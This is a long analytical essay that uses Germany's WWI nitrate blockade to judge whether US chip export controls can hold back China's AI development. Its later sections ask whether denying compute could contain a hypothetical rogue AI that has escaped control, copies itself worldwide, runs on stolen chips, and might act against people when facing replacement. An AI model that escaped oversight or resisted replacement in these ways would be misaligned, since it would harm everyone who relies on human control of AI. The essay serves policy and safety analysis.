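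Some of Huawei's chips also contained foreign parts. When the Canadian firm TechInsights took several apart in 2025, it found circuits from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies. Huawei had been using up foreign stocks, much as German acid makers used up saltpetre in 1915 while BASF was building its plant. The November 2026 rule makes it harder to build up such stocks again because it narrows the ways chip factories can accept advanced work from designers the United States has not approved.

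Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In April 2025 it presented a system of 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system had 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system had nearly twice the computing power and used about four times the electricity. By that estimate, roughly three Huawei chips matched one of Nvidia's. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than the extra chips. Siemens-Schuckert had made a similar tradeoff with its zinc-wound motors, which ran but were heavier and wasted more power.

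These figures are from 2025, and Huawei has very likely raised its output and improved its chips since. But Nvidia has improved its chips too, so China's industry can fall further behind even as it grows.

### Moving chips and copying stronger models

A developer that cannot get more chips can reassign the ones it has, for example by serving fewer customers and using the freed chips for training. This diversion, like taking nitrogen from fertiliser, has a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. If a company with that split stopped all its experiments, it could increase its training compute by only a third, and it would have no new ideas for its next model.

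Distillation saves far more, because a developer that sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger one. The Business Times describes low development costs as a key advantage of Chinese AI companies, and one that American measures against distillation now threaten.

But distillation still depends on an import, namely access to a better foreign model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at detecting and blocking such use. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. The safeguards and the chip rule reinforce each other, because a developer that can copy less needs more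 compute of its own.

### How far Chinese models trail

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the new restrictions could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. This forecast does not prove that the gap has already grown.

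Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, reportedly expects worse delays. People familiar with the matter said it has usually released a major model every six months, and that the interval could grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas compute. With a year between releases, its latest model would be six months old on average, instead of three. If each new model were still as close to the American frontier on release day as before, Moonshot would trail by about three months more on average, and by six months more just before each release. The gap would be larger if the models were also weaker.

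The estimate comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause. It still suggests that Moonshot relied heavily on rented chips. If the company could easily have replaced them with Huawei's chips or cleverer methods, it would not expect its releases to take twice as long.

Seven months is a small gap after three years of controls. It may mean that chips matter less than the American government thought, or that China was still getting plenty of them. The controls changed several times, and Chinese developers were renting and smuggling chips, distilling models and improving their methods at the same time, so the gap cannot measure the effect of any one of these.

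### Whether better algorithms can replace chips

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. On 23 November 2026, for example, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model whose new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Its smaller size makes it much cheaper to run.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in an earlier study that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gains that large would make a chip shortage look easy to overcome. To find out where they came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older versions. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together,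 all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9.

They then trained both designs at several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extended to the amount of compute that developers were using in 2023, the trend gives these savings:

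| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---:|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes, which both save more compute at larger scale, account for 88% of the total savings on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the decade of new algorithms would have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law predicts over ten years.

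Many of the best algorithmic ideas help only developers who have a lot of chips. They are also hard to discover on small machines, where they may look useless. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The result depends on a very long extrapolation from models thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use, so small errors in the measured trend would change the total a great deal. Even 3,360 falls short of the earlier estimate by an unexplained factor of 6.5. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out the later training methods that taught models to reason at length. Leading Chinese developers already train with far more than 10¹⁶ operations, at a scale where the Transformer works very well, so they would lose only the further gains from growing larger.

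Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some algorithms work better at scale but thinks this matters less than the figures suggest. He says companies probably compare each new model with last year's methods, not with those of 2012. In an invented example, a company triples its compute and finds that its new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. If it had tested both at the old scale, it would have found the new methods 2.5 times as efficient. If the real numbers are similar, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would still make good progress. Davidson wants AI companies to publish those numbers, which would help settle the question.

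Even fast progress in efficiency takes time to make up for a large shortage of compute. If efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute needs about 27 months to match what the rival can do today. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues find, 2.1-fold a year, it needs just over three years. The rival will also have advanced by then, and it can often use the same ideas. But a government that wants to keep an adversary from reaching a fixed level of ability delays it by only those two or three years.

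### Whether researchers can replace compute

A developer short of chips could hire more researchers, who might design better experiments and waste fewer of them. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

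The paper's method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The paper uses headcounts, wages and chip rental prices from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. It estimates how strongly the ratio of compute to staff followed the ratio of wages to compute prices. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute quite easily.

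The second version of the model assumes that research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so cheaper chips do not necessarily allow more experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers do not help without extra experiments.

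The difference is enormous in practice. Using the formula from the German case, and assuming that compute makes up half of research costs, a 90% cut in compute would have these effects:

| Elasticity | Research effort left | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

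Neither estimate is strong enough to justify choosing a row. The authors had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version they also control for training compute, which therefore appears on both sides of the equation. This helps explain the model's almost perfect fit and makes the near-zero result hard to trust. They acknowledge that the constant ratio also means the number of large experiments never changes in their data.

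The first estimate has a different weakness. Companies bought far more compute over these years partly because larger models worked better, and they might have done so even if chips had not become cheaper relative to staff. The method would count some of that growth as substitution.

Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI could take over research from humans but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

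### The faster progress of 2026

New data from OpenAI seemed at first as if they might help. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when the model predicts the text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI systems, analyses the figures, which cover 13 models tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

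An acceleration this sharp could come from better ideas or from more chips. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the research it had accumulated in that time all at once and used compute it already had in reserve. This fits the timing described in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same, and that the rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3.

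The measure may also exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI took its measurements, and the company admits that its sample of text is small. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief scientist, points out that the figure misses everything a model learns in the later stage of training, where it practises tasks such as writing code. Two broader indices of ability do not show the same break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use long answers.

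METR's investigation of Anthropic is better evidence on whether labour can replace compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads it as showing that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed because AI was doing research, rather than because compute grew faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this makes it very unlikely that extra labour is useless without extra chips (an elasticity of zero), at least for a company with as much compute as Anthropic. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute would slow research later.

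A developer under a blockade could not simply copy this, because the extra labour at Anthropic came from AI models, which also need chips to run. German chemists, by contrast, could keep working without saltpetre. If AI did all of a company's research and the company lost 90% of its compute, it would lose 90% of its research labour as well as 90% of its experiments, so its research effort would fall by 90% whatever the elasticity. Human researchers would soften the loss, but less so the more of their work the company had handed to AI.

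## Whether the German case shows that denying compute would fail

Germany lost its supply of nitrate and went on making shells until November 1918. One could argue from this that an inventive adversary would also get round a blockade on compute. The argument needs six premises:

1. The adversary can replace the input it has lost, or do the same work with much less of it.
2. It already has the replacement or can find it quickly.
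3. Its stock lasts until the replacement is ready.
4. It controls the land, energy, labour and factories that the replacement needs.
5. It can take what is still missing from uses it values less.
6. The contest lasts long enough for the replacement to matter.

The conclusion is that denial delays the adversary and raises its costs but does not stop it.

German nitric acid satisfied all six premises. Edible fat failed the first, and ethylene glycol failed the last because it came too late. If all six hold, the conclusion follows, but whether denial "stops" an adversary depends on the deadline. A blockade that delays an adversary by two years stops it from doing anything it had to do within those two years. A false premise doesn't prove that denial works either, since the adversary may need less of the input than everyone thought, as the German army did with rubber.

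The premises may hold for one adversary but not another. A state such as China has its own territory, industry and laboratories. The other adversary considered here is a hypothetical AI system that has escaped human control and is improving its own software.

### What could replace compute

Chile saltpetre had much in common with AI chips. It came from one region through a few harbours, in ships that a navy could see, count and turn back. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued similarly that governments can detect compute, measure it and keep people from getting it, and that only a few suppliers make it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats their argument.

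Germany's replacement for imported nitrate was much harder to control than a replacement for imported chips would be. Nitrogen is in all air, and BASF could build its converters from German steel and run them on German coke. To make the most advanced chips itself, a state needs machines that only one Dutch company makes. Germany would have been in a similar position if only Britain had made high-pressure compressors.

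But a developer can also improve its software, which takes no factory. *The Closing Window* (2026), which warns that governments could become unable to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10,000 times as much compute as a single consumer chip can provide. One chip would be enough after about eight years at the slower rate, or just over two at the faster one. The paper argues that controls on compute would probably be unworkable by then.

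Those estimates come from an industry that was buying more chips every year, and some of the gains appear only at large scale. The question is whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu model this for AI systems that do their own research:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and F is research effort, which combines chips for experiments with the work of researchers. The number φ determines whether further improvements get easier or harder to find, λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way, and θ is a constant. As the algorithms improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers.

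If researchers can easily replace chips, with an elasticity above 1, effort grows along with A, and progress becomes explosive if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the lack of chips limits effort. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, for example, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double effort. Progress would then become explosive only if φ were greater than 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could also make progress explosive. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

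Even with a ceiling on effort, the algorithms would keep improving, though at a declining percentage rate, so a rogue AI might still become dangerously capable without an intelligence explosion. Both adversaries can therefore replace some compute with software, but nobody knows how much.

People who want to restrict compute disagree about how far this undermines their plans. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that governments could prevent dangerous training by building a "Compute Pause Button", partly through changes to chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and recommends combining caps with legal measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research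 into algorithms as well as training compute.

The Allies could not forbid research at BASF, whereas a treaty could restrict research in states that joined and complied with it. A rogue AI would not obey the treaty, but it might start with weaker methods if people had stopped looking for better ones.

### Finding the replacement in time

China already makes AI chips, much as BASF already made ammonia in 1914. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese inventors as to have held them back. The German case partly supports this. The shortage brought money and urgency to processes chemists had already developed, but produced few new ones during the war.

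Secrecy can also slow an adversary down, as BASF's secrecy probably slowed its foreign rivals. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen security around algorithmic techniques and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The comparison with BASF is imperfect, since a thief can copy a file far more easily than a working ammonia plant.

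A self-improving AI might find replacements much faster than BASF did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which expects AI to speed up technology and then industry, gives a formula for research effort. Leaving out one further exponent, it is

C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is the amount of thinking and P stands for physical inputs such as laboratories. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending. With 1,000 times as much thinking and only a thousandth of the laboratories, effort would still rise about 16-fold.

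This formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, so enough thinking can make up for almost any lack of equipment. BASF's experience gives reason to doubt that. Its first converter tubes burst after 80 hours of exposure to hot hydrogen, and faster thinking would not have shortened that test. If testing and building took half of the 50 months between Haber's demonstration and the opening of Oppau, even instant thinking would have saved only 25 months. An AI that works on software has fewer such delays, but it still has to run experiments, which require chips.

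### Stocks on someone else's premises

Germany's saltpetre had to last until the acid plants were ready, and it only just did. A state denied new chips can keep using its old ones for years, but its stock falls further behind its rivals'. That matters a great deal in a race, but much less if the state wants to train one particular model and already has enough chips to do it.

A rogue AI would be in a weaker position than Germany, which held its own stock of saltpetre. The AI might already be running on rented or stolen chips when anyone noticed, and those would be a stock of a kind, but a provider could end the rental or an owner could switch off the machines.

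Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a short period after an escape when a highly capable system has not yet spread or built up reserves and still depends on compute that people can identify. Denying it compute should work best then, but only if somebody notices the escape in time, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework.

A government that notices an attack may still not know who is behind it, whereas Britain in 1914 knew which ports to watch. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American think tank RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

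### Land, power and factories

A large state has land, workers and power stations. China can supply the extra electricity that its less efficient chips use and the factories to make more of them, but it cannot yet supply the best machines for those factories. This premise therefore holds for a state except in the case of those machines, which are the focus of American policy.

Germany had a workforce to make its substitutes, which a rogue AI would lack at the start. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production, and power. People run nearly all of it now. BASF had 13,500 workers at Leuna in 1923, and a rogue AI would have to find people willing to work for it or manage without them.

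The shortage of human helpers could also hold back the AI's research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and those that only humans can do, and treats them as complements. On that assumption, an AI without human help would get no research done until it could do every task itself. That result is too strict to take literally, since a researcher can often skip a task and accept a worse result. But an AI that works well inside a company, with engineers to repair the machines, might do much worse outside it.

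One objection is that AI may soon run factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a technology explosion will drive explosive industrial growth. If robots did most of the work, an AI that controlled them would have much of what Germany had. This is a reason to be careful about who controls the robots, but a newly escaped system would still have no factories. A government might also shelter a rogue AI and give it territory. The AI's opponents would then face a state as well.

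### When a rogue AI has already spread

Once an AI has copied itself around the world, its lack of territory may protect it, because there is no border to blockade. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked for ways the United States could act alone, at short notice and worldwide. He assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers and threatened people on a large scale.

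The most violent option was to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might shield the data centres, while the pulses could cripple the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.

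He also considered shutting down the internet. The network has so many alternative connections that a complete shutdown is probably infeasible, and even a successful one would contain the AI without removing it.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more promising, though highly speculative. One idea is a program that copies itself and uses up computing power wherever the rogue AI has spread. Another is an AI that hunts down the rogue AI. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could find on scattered devices. If an AI's ability depends on compute, this advantage could make up for the limits people would have to put on the hunter to keep it under control.

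Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention and planning with other countries are essential. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread, and is compatible with Gruetzemacher's hope of catching one earlier. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's study before publication, so their views are not entirely independent.

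Gruetzemacher ranks the possible responses by severity. The mildest stay within a single data centre, the middle ones shut down groups of data centres and parts of the network, and the most severe cut off power and production, which could harm billions of people. He warns that the middle measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

These measures would also hurt the people carrying them out, far more than the blockade of Germany hurt Britain. Hospitals, water companies and food suppliers use the same networks and electricity as the AI. A government might therefore hesitate during the short period when denial would work best. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing society for shutdowns, so that they do less damage and leaders are more willing to order them.

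### Taking compute from other uses

A state can move chips from consumer services to whatever it cares about most. Germany did the same with nitrogen, moving it from fertilizer to explosives, and people went hungry. Few people would suffer as badly from losing a chatbot, so a state under a chip blockade could divert more of its supply before the public resisted. But it can divert those chips only once, and its companies would lose the income that pays for new ones.

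*Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison 2025) finds such diversion throughout three centuries of blockades and sanctions. The hardship fell on ordinary people even when the attacker had tried to spare them.

A rogue AI has no civilians whose supplies it could divert. It can move its chips between running copies of itself and doing research, but all of its compute is already working for it. This premise is therefore much weaker for an AI than for a state. Taking over more machines would add to the AI's supply rather than reallocate it, and whether the AI could do so depends on how well other people defend those machines.

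### How long the contest lasts

Germany had time to expand synthetic nitrogen production because the war lasted 51 months. Nitric acid production reached its target after 16 months, and the Leuna plant shipped its first ammonia after almost 33. In a war of one year, the Haber-Bosch process would have contributed very little.

The attacker also needs time. Harrison calculates that German submarines took 14 months to sink the first tenth of the shipping they destroyed in the First World War, and 33 months to sink half. The American chip controls took years to tighten too.

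The rivalry between the United States and China has no fixed end, which gives China time to replace imported chips. If the American aim is to keep China permanently behind, chip controls will probably become less effective as Chinese factories improve. A more modest aim, such as gaining two years to make AI safer, might succeed even if China eventually replaced every imported chip, provided the time was used well. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and they would not try to restrict the pace of AI.

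With a rogue AI, the first hours or days could matter most. It has no time to develop a replacement for its compute if people cut it off before it spreads, but it may have years if they fail. Gruetzemacher also warns that containment alone may only interrupt the threat, because a surviving copy could start again when people restore the networks.

### Success that helped to exhaust Germany

Germany replaced its nitrate but still lost the war, partly because the replacements and the diversion left it short of other things it needed. In the argument so far, replacement counts as a victory for the country under blockade, but someone could draw the opposite lesson from the same case, that denial works by forcing an adversary to use resources it needs elsewhere.

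Broadberry and Harrison support a qualified version of this. They think Germany could have survived "with relative ease" if it had faced only the blockade, but not indefinitely while armies were attacking it on several fronts and the war effort was taking resources from its farms. They find no long war won by economic warfare alone.

A state under chip controls does not face the military half of this pressure. China can spread the cost of a chip industry over many years of peace. It could also respond with force instead of adapting. A country that expects to fall further behind every year may decide to act while it is still strong. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after the United States restricted its oil supply, and Broadberry and Harrison treat this as a classic case of sanctions leading to a wider war.

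The lesson fits a rogue AI somewhat better. Its opponents would want to destroy it as well as contain it, so cutting off compute would be only part of the attack. Every chip it used to defend itself would be one less for research. But its opponents could not rely on war-weariness, because an AI has no hungry population to turn against the war. It may also take risks when cornered. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that knows people will soon replace it might act despite a poor chance of success.

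### What one case can establish

Germany kept fighting for years after it lost its overseas trade, although many people before 1914 had believed that an industrial country would soon collapse without such trade. Anyone who now claims that a capable adversary must give up once it loses an essential import has to explain this counterexample.

We cannot infer from one case how often denial fails. Harrison estimates that at least 80% of what scholars think they know about economic warfare comes from Germany between 1914 and 1945. He and Broadberry call this a "Germany bias". The different outcomes for nitrogen, rubber and fat allow some comparison within the case, but these shortages occurred under the same government, in the same war and with the same coal supply, so they are not independent tests.

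South Africa under sanctions was rich enough to develop its own synthetic oil industry, much as Germany had, but Japan's synthetic and domestic substitutes could not save its economy once American submarines were sinking the ships that connected its empire. According to Broadberry and Harrison, innovation and severe cuts in consumption postponed a progressive collapse but did not avert it. Blockades might be considered more effective if historians had studied Japan as closely as Germany.

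The Cold War offers a closer precedent for chip controls on a state. Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, traces American efforts to limit adversaries' computing power back to its earliest days. The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Broadberry and Harrison report that the restrictions' economic effects were visible but fairly small, and hard to separate from the inefficiency of central planning. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses this history to question whether controls on China will be as powerful as their supporters claim. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, is more confident and expects semiconductor controls to outlast the leverage China gets from its hold on rare earths.

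There is no such precedent for a rogue AI, because none of these governments faced an adversary that could copy itself or was running on their own machines.
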